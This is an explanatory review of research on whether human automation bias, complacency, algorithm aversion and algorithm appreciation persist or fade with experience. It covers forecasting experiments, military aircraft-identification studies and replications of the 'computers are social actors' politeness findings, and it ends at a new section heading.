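# Whether human biases towards automated systems last or fade as automation spreads

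## The biases, how they are measured, and what it would mean for them to last

People who work with automated systems decide many times a day whether to act on a machine's output, such as a possible tumour outlined by software on a scan, an engine warning in a cockpit, or a sales forecast from a statistical model. Researchers have found that people sometimes follow a machine when they should not, and sometimes ignore it when it would have served them better than their own judgement or a colleague's. Most of the evidence comes from short experiments with participants who had never used the system before, so it is unclear whether these errors are lasting features of human judgement or fade as people get used to a system.

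### Four biases

Automation bias means following an automated recommendation, or failing to act because the system raised no alert, when available evidence shows that the system is wrong. It does not include following a wrong recommendation that nobody could have recognised as wrong. Following bad advice is an error of commission. In one experiment, pilots received a false automated alert to shut off an engine, and all of them shut it off, although they said in interviews that they would only have reduced the power to idle. Failing to act because no alert came is an error of omission. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers had a device that flagged conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed near the end of the session, considerably fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they handled the traffic manually.

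Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. The crew of the Korean airliner that Soviet forces shot down in 1983 had relied on wrongly configured automation and never checked their progress by hand. An error of omission is one possible result of complacency. The two often occur together, but a complacent operator may get through a whole career without an accident if the system happens not to fail, and an attentive operator can still miss something.

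Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than equally good or worse human advice. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives the example of a driver who leaves the usual route, loses 20 minutes and thinks little of it. If a navigation device had made the same mistake, many drivers would hesitate to use it again.

Algorithm appreciation is giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to predict where songs would stand in next week's American charts and then showed everyone identical advice. Participants moved their predictions further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from 275 other people.

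### Two founding experiments

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies. In Study 1, 361 participants in a university laboratory played the part of an admissions officer at a business school. From application data such as test scores, interview quality and work experience they predicted how well real past students had done, as a percentile among their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Before the decision that mattered, random assignment put each participant in one of four groups:

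- one group saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants, each followed by the true result;
- another made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the true results;
- a further group did both, and so could compare themselves with the model;
- a control group skipped this stage.

Everyone then chose once whether their pay for ten more applicants would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. Each forecast within five percentiles of the true value earned one dollar.

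In the paid rounds, the model's forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27, which made the model's forecasts worth $1.78 in bonuses and the participants' own $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model make forecasts chose it less often than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them.

The other studies varied the set-up. Study 2 (206 participants) let everyone see both forecasters and found the reluctance under three different payment rules. Studies 3a and 3b (410 and 1,036 participants, recruited online) used a different task, ranking American states by number of departing airline passengers, on which the model made about half as much error as the humans. Study 4 (354 participants) found the same effect when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and the human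 perform. The model outperformed the human for 610 of them, yet those 610 were among the least likely to choose it.

The strength of the effect varies a good deal between studies. For the comparison between people who had seen both forecasters and people who had not seen the model, the published test statistics convert to correlations of roughly 0.38 in Study 1 and 0.15 in Study 3b. The effect was weaker in the task where the model had the bigger lead, though the two tasks also differed in participants, pay and number of paid forecasts. In Study 3a, the drop among those who had watched the model win could have been chance (p = 0.11). The drop was clear (p = 0.002) in the larger Study 3b, which Dietvorst and colleagues ran partly because earlier, similar studies had given weaker results.

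Participants also rated their confidence on a five-point scale. In Study 1, those who had not seen the model perform rated their confidence in it at about 3.1, and those who had rated it at about 2.5 or 2.6. Their confidence in their own forecasts was nearly the same whether or not they had seen their own errors, which were larger than the model's. Most people who rated the model and the human equally still bet on the human. This is a good reason to distinguish trust, which people report, from reliance, which is what they do with a machine's output.

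Logg and colleagues held the advice constant and changed only its label. In their Experiment 1A, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" (the person weighed 164), and guessed again. Half read that the figure was the average of earlier participants' estimates, and the other half read that an algorithm had computed it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm.

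The measure was weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses 100, receives the advice 140 and settles on 120, they have moved 20 of the 40 points towards the advice, so the weight is 20/40 = 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. A person who overshoots the advice scores above 1, and one who moves away from it scores below 0. Logg and colleagues, following common practice, reset these values to 1 and 0 respectively. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. An average can also mislead, because a mean of 0.5 may describe a group in which everyone moves halfway or one in which half adopt the advice and half ignore it.

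In Experiment 1A, participants gave the advice a mean weight of 0.45 when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from a human. Researchers divide such a gap by the standard deviation of the scores to get an effect size, Cohen's d, which they can compare across tasks. The standard deviations here were 0.37 and 0.35, which pool to about 0.36, so d = 0.15/0.36 ≈ 0.42. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the algorithm group would have given the advice more weight than a randomly chosen person from the human group about 62% of the time, so the label is a poor guide to how any individual will weigh the advice.

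Because d depends on spread, it can rise while the raw gap shrinks. In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, 286 participants predicted romantic attraction and gave advice a weight of 0.38 when it came from an algorithm and 0.26 when it came from a person. This gap was smaller than in the weight-guessing task, but d was higher, at 0.44, because the answers varied less. By the convention used here, a negative d means that people rated or used AI less than a human, so both results are positive.

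Logg and colleagues showed 119 researchers the materials from the attraction experiment and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted that people would favour the human advice by 0.14, but the participants had favoured the algorithm by 0.11.

### How both results can hold

Participants in Logg and colleagues' studies had never seen the algorithm make a mistake. Neither had the control groups in Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 paper, who preferred the model or were indifferent between it and the human. People became reluctant to use the model after seeing it make errors. Logg and colleagues make this point too, and complain that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as proof that people generally distrust algorithms, which Dietvorst and colleagues never claimed.

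People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In Experiment 3, Logg and colleagues used the airline task again and let 403 people choose whose estimate would decide their pay, without any information about past performance. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 per cent chose the algorithm, compared with 66 per cent when it was their own. Some of what looks like distrust of machines is therefore attachment to one's own opinion, which people also show when the adviser is human. This attachment cannot explain all of it, because in Study 4 of Dietvorst and colleagues, seeing the model perform made people less willing to use it even though their own forecasts were not an option.

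Whether a study finds a bias can also depend on which response it measures. When people must choose between two forecasters, a slight preference can decide the choice. Measuring how much weight they give to advice captures partial shifts in their judgment. Response times can reveal a reluctance that neither of these measures shows. In an experiment in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a human but agreed with both equally often. The paper models a decision as a process of gathering evidence until it reaches a threshold, and the threshold was higher for algorithmic advice.

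The two founding papers agree on more than their titles suggest. People without experience of an algorithm often trust it at first, and briefly seeing its errors can remove that trust. Dietvorst and colleagues' laboratory sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts. Neither paper followed participants for as long as a week.

### No bias without a standard

Whether a level of reliance, such as a weight of 0.45, is a bias depends on what the correct level would have been, given what the person could know. The advice in the photograph task was almost exactly right, so people who gave it more weight ended up more accurate, but they had no way of knowing how accurate the advice was.

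A person who wants to be accurate should generally average their own estimate with that of a randomly chosen peer, which means giving the peer's advice a weight of 0.5. People usually move only 30 to 35 per cent of the way towards the advice. Logg and colleagues used the averaging rule in a further experiment with 671 participants. They told one group that the advice came from one person picked from a pool of 314, and the other that an algorithm had based it on the estimates of all 314. The one person's advice deserves a weight of 0.5, but by their reckoning the algorithm's deserves a weight of 1, because the participant's own guess adds almost nothing to the combined estimate of 314 people.

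| Source of the advice | Weight people gave | Weight it deserved | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other person | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Algorithm using 314 estimates | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

The participants appreciated the algorithm, in that they gave its advice more weight than the person's. But relative to what the advice was worth, they underweighted the algorithm's far more than the person's. The two measures would therefore give opposite answers about whether their behaviour improved with practice. If the weight on the algorithm fell to 0.24, the appreciation would disappear, but the estimates would get worse.

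The standard is harder to set when the advisers differ in quality. Promberger and Baron found in 2006 that people who imagined themselves as patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. Logg and colleagues object that nobody knows how much weight a single doctor deserves, so the preference is not evidence that people were rational or irrational. Scholars also disagree about whether the definition of algorithm aversion should include such a standard. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably the best option, while others use it for any fundamental disapproval of an algorithm that might be superior.

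Backing a forecaster who is less accurate on average could also be sensible for someone who wants a near-perfect answer and cares little how bad a miss is. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* reports later research in which Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, a doctoral student, suggest that people may accept human forecasters' more variable performance for a better chance at a very good forecast. This defence does not fit the 2015 data well. In every group in Study 3b, participants thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect prediction. Even among participants who held that belief, 55 per cent of those who had seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 63 per cent of those who had not.

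*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a general way to set a standard for how much people should rely on a system. It compares a person with an ideal decision-maker who draws the best possible conclusions from the available information. People over-rely if they follow the system more often than this ideal decision-maker would, and under-rely if they follow it less often. A second benchmark is the best score anyone could reach while following the system as often as the person does. People who score below this are following the system in the wrong cases.

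Suppose that a person and a system disagree on 20 yes-or-no cases, that the system is right in 14 of them, and that the person follows it in 14 of the 20, chosen at random. The person will on average be right in 11.6 cases, which is 70 per cent of the 14 where the system is right plus 30 per cent of the 6 where it is wrong. If nothing in the cases indicates who is right, the best policy is to follow the system every time and get 14, so the person relies on it too little and loses 2.4 correct answers. If the cases do contain clear signs of who is right, the best policy is to follow the system only in the 14 cases where it is right and get all 20. By that standard the person relies on the system at the correct rate, and the entire loss of 8.4 answers comes from failing to tell good advice from bad.

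Calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a system and how often it is right. It can look perfect even in someone who decides almost at random when to rely on the system. Practice could also improve calibration alone, since a worker might learn within a week that a system is right about 70 per cent of the time without ever learning to recognise when it is wrong.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, measures automation bias by counting the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to a system's wrong answer, a method it takes from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues. This measure has a built-in standard, because the correct answer is known and the person had already found it. However, it requires a recorded first judgement, which many real workplaces never collect, and it misses people who looked at the system's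 answer before forming a view. The rate also depends on which cases are included in the denominator. If a person sees 100 cases, the system wrongly contradicts a correct judgement in 10, and the person gives way in 4, the rate is 4 per cent of all cases or 40 per cent of those in which the error was possible. A more accurate system would lower the 4 per cent figure even if the person gave way just as readily.

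### Three kinds of change

When people say that humans will "get used to" AI, they may mean that one person gains practice, that a population grows familiar with machines, or that the machines improve. Each of these can change the measured biases on its own.

Practice effects are changes within one person as they gain experience with a system. By her five-hundredth case, a radiologist has had the chance to see where the system fails. To measure these effects, researchers have to follow the same people over time while the system stays the same. They should also report whether participants received outcome feedback, meaning the correct answer after each decision, because without it a person can repeat a task for years and learn little about the system.

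A population can grow familiar with a kind of machine even if no individual gets much practice with it. Logg and colleagues give the example of weather forecasts. Most people now accept a meteorological model's forecast over a neighbour's, though few have checked its record, because they grew up with forecasts that everybody used. Fashion advice from an algorithm is newer and may meet more resistance. Detecting this kind of change would require giving newcomers in different years the same task with the same machine. Meta-analyses that sort two decades of studies by date come close to this, but the machines and tasks in those studies also changed.

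When a system improves, the standard for judging bias changes, so a person's measured bias can change even if their habits do not. Suppose someone defers to the system whenever they disagree with it. If the system is right in 60 of every 100 disagreements, this habit causes 40 errors. If a new version is right in 95, the same habit causes 5, and the measured bias falls by seven-eighths. The person still defers every time, including in the 5 cases where the system is wrong. For someone who always overrules the system, the same improvement raises the number of errors from 60 to 95.

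People may also react differently to better machines. Dietvorst and colleagues presumed that people would keep using an algorithm after seeing it err if its lead over human forecasters were large enough, but no algorithm in their studies had such a lead. They did not think it urgent to find out how large the lead must be, because algorithms rarely had a larger lead in practice than in these studies. They cited a meta-analysis from 2000 of 136 studies, in which algorithms beat human forecasters by 10 per cent on average, but that average cannot be used to estimate the lead today.

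### What it would mean for a bias to last

A bias is temporary if it fades as people gain experience, without any change in the task. Evidence of this would be a group of users whose reliance on an unchanged system moves closer to the correct level over repeated sessions and stays close when they return after a break. A drop in average trust would not be enough evidence, since people may rate a system lower and still keep following it.

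A situational bias depends on certain conditions of the task or workplace and lasts as long as they do. Strong evidence of one would be that experienced users' bias changes when a condition is altered and returns when it is restored. Some evidence suggests this pattern, though much of it compares different people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had tested domain experts on tasks that matched their work. Several of the nine had recruited online workers for judgements in which they had neither knowledge nor a stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, while those of the nine that tested experts on realistic tasks found much weaker bias. The survey suggests that participants in many experiments had no incentive to review the advice properly. That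 may be right, but experts also know more about tasks in their own field, and a comparison across studies cannot separate the effect of incentive from that of knowledge.

Other conditions matter too. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an experiment on national-security decisions, found that responses changed with the difficulty of the task and with whether the decision aid was described as highly competent. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites conflicting findings on time pressure. People short of time depended more on automation in one study and less in another.

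A structural bias remains after practice, feedback and familiarity, across a range of tasks and settings. It is the hardest kind of bias to establish, because researchers must show that it does not fade. They would need to find experienced users who had received outcome feedback and had reason to care about accuracy, but still erred in the same direction in several unrelated kinds of work. An error that lasted ten years in one workplace would not be enough, because if nobody there learned which decisions were wrong, the error might depend on the missing feedback and so be situational.

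A study that finds no change in a bias is also weak evidence that the bias lasts. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* sets out in advance how to interpret its results. It compares people's choice between human and AI advice with and without a chance to see that the AI's advice is of expert-like quality, with 206 participants per condition. A significant rise in choices of AI counts as a reduction in aversion, a significant fall as an increase, and anything else as no evidence of change. To show that aversion lasts, rather than just fail to find a change, a study has to be large enough to rule out any fade that would matter. Seeing the quality of some advice also gives people far less experience than months of use.

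The same behaviour can be partly temporary, partly situational and partly structural. Suppose new staff accept 30 per cent of a system's errors, experienced staff 15 per cent, and experienced staff with enough time to check 5 per cent. Of the original 30 percentage points, 15 were temporary and 10 were situational. The remaining 5 may be structural, unless somebody finds another condition that changes them.

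Nobody can yet give such figures for real systems with confidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, states that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Its source for this is a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which predates today's chatbots. One of the report's headings says that automation bias "persists with new AI tools", but the evidence under it concerns the bias recurring with new technology, not lasting in a person who has used one tool for years.

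The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a recent randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-generated suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and when they held more favourable attitudes to AI. The extra effort is part of the task, so a designer could remove it, while the attitudes might fade or harden with use. The report finds little longitudinal research of any kind on sustained use of chatbots, and it warns policymakers that short-term adjustment to a new tool can be hard to distinguish from a more persistent shift in how people make decisions.

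## What people expect of a machine before they have used it

People who have never used a system have not seen it succeed or fail, so they have to decide how far to rely on it from their general beliefs about machines. Some of these beliefs favour the machine, such as that computers are consistent and never make careless mistakes, while others count against it, such as that computers are alien or a threat. Many people hold both kinds. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. They found that 73 per cent agreed that AI has many beneficial applications and 43 per cent that it is dangerous, so at least 16 per cent must have agreed with both. About 46 per cent thought that AI was on balance more accurate than humans.

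Such beliefs can affect performance as well as opinions. In *Agency beliefs, interaction, and performance when learning with computers*, older adults worked with a partner to agree on names for abstract shapes. Those who believed the partner was a computer took longer, made more mistakes, changed their answers more often and later remembered them in less detail than those who believed it was human.

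### How one belief can produce opposite errors

Believing that machines are nearly perfect leads people to rely on them heavily at first and to drop them after a mistake. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that a program works and is right 99 per cent of the time, and a 5 per cent chance that it is faulty and is right half the time. The newcomer then expects it to be right about 97 per cent of the time. Errors are 50 times as common in a faulty program as in a working one, so after one error, by Bayes' rule, the chance that the program works falls to 28 per cent and its expected accuracy to 63 per cent.

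The same person thinks a human adviser is equally likely to be good (right 85 per cent of the time) or mediocre (65 per cent). They expect a new adviser to be right 75 per cent of the time, and still expect 71 per cent after one error.

If the program is right 90 per cent of the time, this person relies on it too much before its first error and too little just after. Although each step of their reasoning is sound, they go wrong because the possibilities they started with did not include a good but imperfect program.

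People do seem to reason roughly like this, though less sharply. *Algorithmic appreciation or aversion*, a master's thesis by de Jong (2020), summarises earlier research as showing that people tend to overtrust computers, react strongly to their mistakes, and lose far less trust in humans who make similar ones. Dietvorst and colleagues list a desire for perfect forecasts among the causes earlier writers proposed for algorithm aversion, but add that most of those writings relied on anecdote. In their own first study, people who had seen the model err were only modestly less confident in it than people who had not.

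### Prejudice against machines

Turel and Kalhan (2023) suggested instead that people start with an unconscious prejudice against AI, as a different and threatening "species" whose behaviour they do not know. They also suggested that people try to override this prejudice, as they often do with prejudices against other humans.

They measured it with the implicit association test, in which people sort words or pictures as fast as they can with two keys. In a typical version for AI, AI and unpleasant words share one key in the first round, while humans and pleasant words share the other. The pairings swap in the next round. Someone who sorts faster when AI shares a key with unpleasant words is scored as having a negative association with AI. The score is the difference between the person's average response times in the two rounds, divided by the spread of their times. With averages of 700 and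 850 milliseconds and a spread of 300, the score would be 0.5.

Turel and Kalhan used the test in two studies, with 675 and 317 participants. They ran two more, with 255 and 332 participants, to rule out other explanations. Participants were somewhat willing to rely on algorithmic advice, but those with stronger implicit prejudice were less willing. The prejudice influenced their decisions less once they had learnt how well the algorithm performed.

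Turel and Kalhan explain this by combining two ideas from psychology. People who lack better information let a gut feeling about an option guide their choice, and people base a judgement on whatever information comes readily to mind and seems relevant. Newcomers to an algorithm have only the feeling. Once they can see a record of the algorithm's performance, they give the feeling less weight because the record is more informative. Turel and Kalhan therefore describe algorithm aversion as short-lived.

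This conclusion needs two qualifications. First, people can still have a feeling after it stops influencing their decisions, and someone who has learnt to trust one diagnostic program may be as uneasy as before about the next. Second, knowing how an algorithm performs can make people less willing to use it, as it did for participants who saw the model's errors in the 2015 forecasting experiments. The two findings are compatible if people replace their initial belief with the performance record, then rely on the algorithm more or less depending on how the record compares with what they expected.

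The implicit test is also noisy, so a person's score can change noticeably between sittings. It may still pick up something that questionnaires miss. *Dissociation Between Users’ Explicit and Implicit Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that people's stated attitudes toward AI can differ from their results on such indirect measures.

### Reliance among people who know more about AI

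Horowitz and Kahn examined whether people's reliance on AI depends on how much they already know about it. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most of these ten, they received a recommendation after their first answer and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the recommendation was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

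People's prior beliefs affected how they used these descriptions. They switched most often for a human analyst with extensive training, but when the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for the algorithm than for the human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even a half-finished algorithm to a human who might make mistakes. Participants with above-average trust in AI in general switched substantially more often when the algorithm was well tested. Those with below-average trust paid little attention to how much it had been tested, which suggests that general distrust can keep people from using information that ought to reduce it.

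The researchers also scored each participant's familiarity with AI (from news or friends, for example), knowledge of it (two quiz questions) and experience with it (programming and using AI applications), and combined the three scores into an index. The table gives the predicted share of rounds with AI advice in which an otherwise average person would change their answer.

| Measure | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
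|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

On every measure, people in the middle switched most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to beginners' overconfidence. In their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little think they understand it, and people who know a lot also know its limits.

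Switching could still be the right choice, however, because the advice was correct in about half of the rounds. There were only two possible answers, so the advice contradicted participants about half of the time, however skilled they were. A switching rate of 25 per cent therefore means that people gave way in about half of these disagreements, and a rate of 16 per cent means about a third. Neither figure shows whether they gave way when the advice was right. There is some evidence that people with more AI background chose better. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the accuracy with which they used the algorithm's advice rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. The top of the knowledge curve is based on only 25 of about 9,000 participants, those who answered both quiz questions correctly.

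### Why this does not show that anyone changes

The survey measured each person's AI background once, so the table's three columns describe different people. The table can't show whether each person moves from wariness through overconfidence to good judgement.

The same pattern could arise in a population where nobody ever changes. Suppose that cautious people switch in 15 per cent of rounds all their lives, and compliant people in 30 per cent. The group with the least AI background would average 20 per cent if two-thirds of its members were cautious, the middle group 25 per cent if one-third were, and the top group 16 per cent if 14 out of 15 were. These are the figures for the combined index. The pattern would require only that compliant people read a little about AI and that cautious people are more likely to study it in depth.

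Statistical controls for education, age and similar traits reduce this problem, but they cannot account for unmeasured differences in temperament or interest. To show that learning about AI changes reliance, researchers would have to test the same people before and after they learn, or randomly assign some people to a course and compare them with the rest. Neither design would show the effect of practice with a particular system, because the index measures exposure to AI in general and no participant had used the experiment's algorithm before.

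The same difficulty affects a later comparison with soldiers in training. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the survey group followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the cadets did so in 3.9 per cent. For trials with wrong advice alone, the predicted rates were about 18 and 8 per cent after adjusting for several differences between the groups.

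The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits and also more worried about its dangers. Among the public, people who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets those who disagreed were the larger group, by 7 points. The cadets also took more notice of how well tested an adviser was, and switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested one (8.5 against 4.6 per cent of trials), whether it was an algorithm or a human.

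Kahn and colleagues think training probably gave the cadets more realistic expectations, though they say they cannot prove it. Their own analysis offers little support, because once they accounted for being a cadet, neither AI background nor beliefs about AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. The analysis looked for a steady rise or fall with background, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey. The cause of the cadets' advantage remains unknown.

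Many other differences between the cadets and the public could explain the results. The cadets were far better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than chance. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets were also mostly men, and all attended one American institution. They expected to use such systems in their careers, and they took the test three years later than the public. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding of AI had changed little in those years, but accept that some of the cadets' greater AI background must come from the spread of AI tools since 2022.

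The paper also reports that the two groups rejected correct AI advice equally often, in 45.1 and 44.4 per cent of trials, and concludes that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not reduce algorithm aversion. This conclusion is doubtful because the trial totals appear to include rounds in which the participant already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. If the 702 members of the public each had five easy rounds, and four in nine of these came with AI advice, there would be 1,560 easy rounds with advice, close to the paper's total of 1,592. The same calculation for the cadets gives 524, and the paper's total is 516. Most of the supposed rejections may therefore be agreements, which would make the similar percentages weak evidence about aversion.

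### When computers became ordinary

Repeating an old experiment decades later is a better way to see whether expectations fade as a technology spreads, and researchers have done this for a well-known finding about politeness to computers. Politeness is also a response that people bring to a machine before they know much about it, though it is not the same as relying on the machine's advice.

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that people apply social rules to computers, an idea that became known as "computers are social actors", or CASA. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) recounts that people returned computers' politeness, applied gender stereotypes to them and favoured those on their own team, even while denying that computers deserved such treatment.

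Nass, Moon and Carney described the politeness experiment in *Are people polite to computers* (1999). Each student worked through facts about American culture on a computer, then took a test and read an evaluation on the same machine. The evaluation praised the computer's performance as a tutor. The student then rated the computer, either on that machine, on an identical one elsewhere, or on paper. People tend to rate a human teacher more kindly when the teacher asks than when a third party does, and the students treated the computer the same way. They gave higher ratings on the machine they were rating than on the other machine or on paper. A second study with computers that spoke gave the same result. Each study had 30 participants.

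Nass and Byron Reeves, who wrote a book together about these effects, argued that the response was structural, in this report's terms, and that experience should make no difference to it. They reasoned that human brains evolved in a world where only living creatures, mostly other humans, gave rich social signals, and that a few decades with computers are too short to change an automatic reaction.

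Heyselaar (2023) tested this claim in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* by repeating the experiment with the original scripts and 132 participants from a Dutch university.

| Average rating of the computer | Original study | Heyselaar's replication |
|---|---|---|
| On the same computer | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| On a different computer | 4.5 | 5.7 |

The replication did not find the difference. The original's test statistic converts to an effect size of about 1.6, which is very large. The replication's effect size was −0.03, with a rough 95 per cent interval from −0.37 to 0.31. That interval excludes anything like the original effect, but not a small one.

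Heyselaar concludes that the response depends on novelty. The original participants used computers daily, but mostly for word processing and email, and a computer that taught and praised was new to them. She finds a similar pattern in studies of robot tutors, where children at first learnt more than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. People who talked to a chatbot over three weeks also rated it less likeable and less intimate with each conversation. Heyselaar then sorts earlier CASA experiments by how new the technology was, and finds the effect for a talking navigation system in 2005 but not for robots in 2021. This sorting is less convincing, because she already knew the results when she did it, and she has to count a text chatbot in 2003 as no longer new.

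The replication may have failed for several other reasons. The original effect may have been much smaller than it looked. With ten people in each group, only a difference of about 0.9 or more would have been statistically significant, so any significant result was bound to look large. The effect also had limits early on. Aharoni and Fridlund cite a 2003 experiment in which people behaved more socially when they believed their partner in a text-based task was a human rather than a computer.

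Heyselaar raises the possibility that participants were polite to both machines. People are now used to devices that share data, so they may have assumed that the first computer would see what they typed into the second. The averages fit this fairly well, since ratings on the same computer were about the same as in the original study and ratings on the other computer were higher. If politeness had disappeared, one might expect ratings on the same computer to have fallen to the level of the more candid ones. Averages from American students in the 1990s and Dutch students in 2022 are not strictly comparable, so this is only a hint. Ratings on paper, which no computer would see, could have helped to settle the matter, but Heyselaar left out that condition, reasoning that people may answer differently on paper anyway. She also notes that she could not obtain the original model of computer and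 that politeness is only one of the social responses in the theory.

Comparisons between age groups give some support to the idea that these biases fade. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* found no effect in people aged 18 to 29 but found one in older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, and suggests that familiarity is the likely cause. In *Being a nice partner*, older adults rated conversational agents as more pleasant when the agent asked for the rating than when a human experimenter did, but younger adults did not. However, a 50-year-old has usually spent more years using computers than a 20-year-old, so if the effect faded with practice, the older group should show it least. The age difference fits better with some effect of age itself, or with younger people having grown up among such machines, which would be a change between generations rather than within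 a person.

In *Is the Media Equation a Flash in the Pan*, Pfeifer and Bickmore (2011) followed 25 people, aged 55 to 68, for six weeks. Each day participants could discuss their walking with an animated exercise counsellor on their home computer. At the end of each session, they reported how many minutes they had walked the day before, either to the counsellor or on a plain text screen. A pedometer recorded their steps. People like to report good behaviour, so the researchers checked whether participants were more likely to log in after a day with more steps.

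People in both groups were more likely to log in after active days. Over 40 days this tendency almost disappeared among those who reported to the text screen, but it grew among those who reported to the character. The study was small, and people may have logged in after active days for reasons other than wanting to impress, such as enthusiasm for the programme. Still, it is direct evidence against the idea that social responses to machines always wear off. Whether they fade or strengthen may depend on whether the machine behaves like a person.

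### Whether new machines bring the old expectations back

How long an expectation-based bias lasts depends partly on whether users can see how the machine performs. If they can, their initial beliefs probably affect how they use that machine only temporarily. Turel and Kalhan's results suggest this, although they do not show what happens over months of use. When performance stays hidden, initial beliefs may keep guiding decisions indefinitely, and the bias is then situational. This evidence does not establish that such a bias is structural.

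Getting used to one machine may not carry over to the next. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* cites Heyselaar's replication but predicts that people will treat chatbots as social actors, because chatbots are still new and give stronger social signals than a desktop computer could. The old experiments are also a poor guide to how such a response would develop. As *The User-In-Context Framework* points out, they mostly involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, while current chatbots adapt to their users and remember them.

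Horowitz and Kahn describe a similar cycle for whole technologies. Early excitement leads people to overestimate a new technology, and disappointment then makes them trust it less than it deserves. Once the technology has matured, they become overconfident again, and this overconfidence is more stable. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed people at only one point in time, so they could not test this. If they are right, the final overconfidence would last after the early swings had faded.

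Some researchers expect people to carry over more of what they learned from earlier machines when they encounter a new one. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a proposed extension of CASA in which people gradually develop habits specific to machines and stop applying the ones they use with other people. Someone with such habits might approach a new kind of machine with more realistic expectations, or might wrongly assume that it fails in the same ways as the old ones. A direct test would randomly assign some people to months of practice with an older kind of system, then give everyone a new kind.

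Even if every user adjusts, a workplace may never be free of the bias. Suppose that staff need three months to replace their initial beliefs about a system with knowledge of its record, and that none of this knowledge carries over to the next system. If their employer changes systems once a year, they will rely on initial beliefs for a quarter of the time, rising to half if it changes systems every six months.

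## Learning from a machine's visible successes and errors

Users who see whether a system was right can replace their initial beliefs with its record. How fast they do so depends on how far each result moves them, which the simplest learning rule expresses in one line:

v ← v + α(r − v)

Here v is the success rate the user expects. The result r is 1 when the system is right and 0 when it is wrong. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap between r and v that the user closes after each result. The arrow means the value on the right becomes the new v.

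Suppose a user expects a system to be right 50 per cent of the time and has a learning rate of 0.2. One success raises the expectation to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, while one error lowers it to 0.4. If the system is actually right 80 per cent of the time, the gap between expectation and truth shrinks by a fifth per trial on average. After ten trials, 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of the gap remains, and the user expects a success rate of about 77 per cent.

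Individual users will be less steady than this average. Someone at 80 per cent drops to 64 after one error, whereas another success would have added only 4 points. Recovering from the error takes three successes in a row. The error moves this user four times as far as a success would because it is more surprising, even if the user has no prejudice against machines. Its influence fades to about a tenth of its original size after ten further results.

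Users also compare the system's accuracy with their own. Someone who thinks the system is right 77 per cent of the time will still overrule it if they believe they are right 85 per cent of the time. Feedback therefore has to correct people's estimates of their own accuracy as well as the machine's.

### Forty share prices and seven rounds of investing

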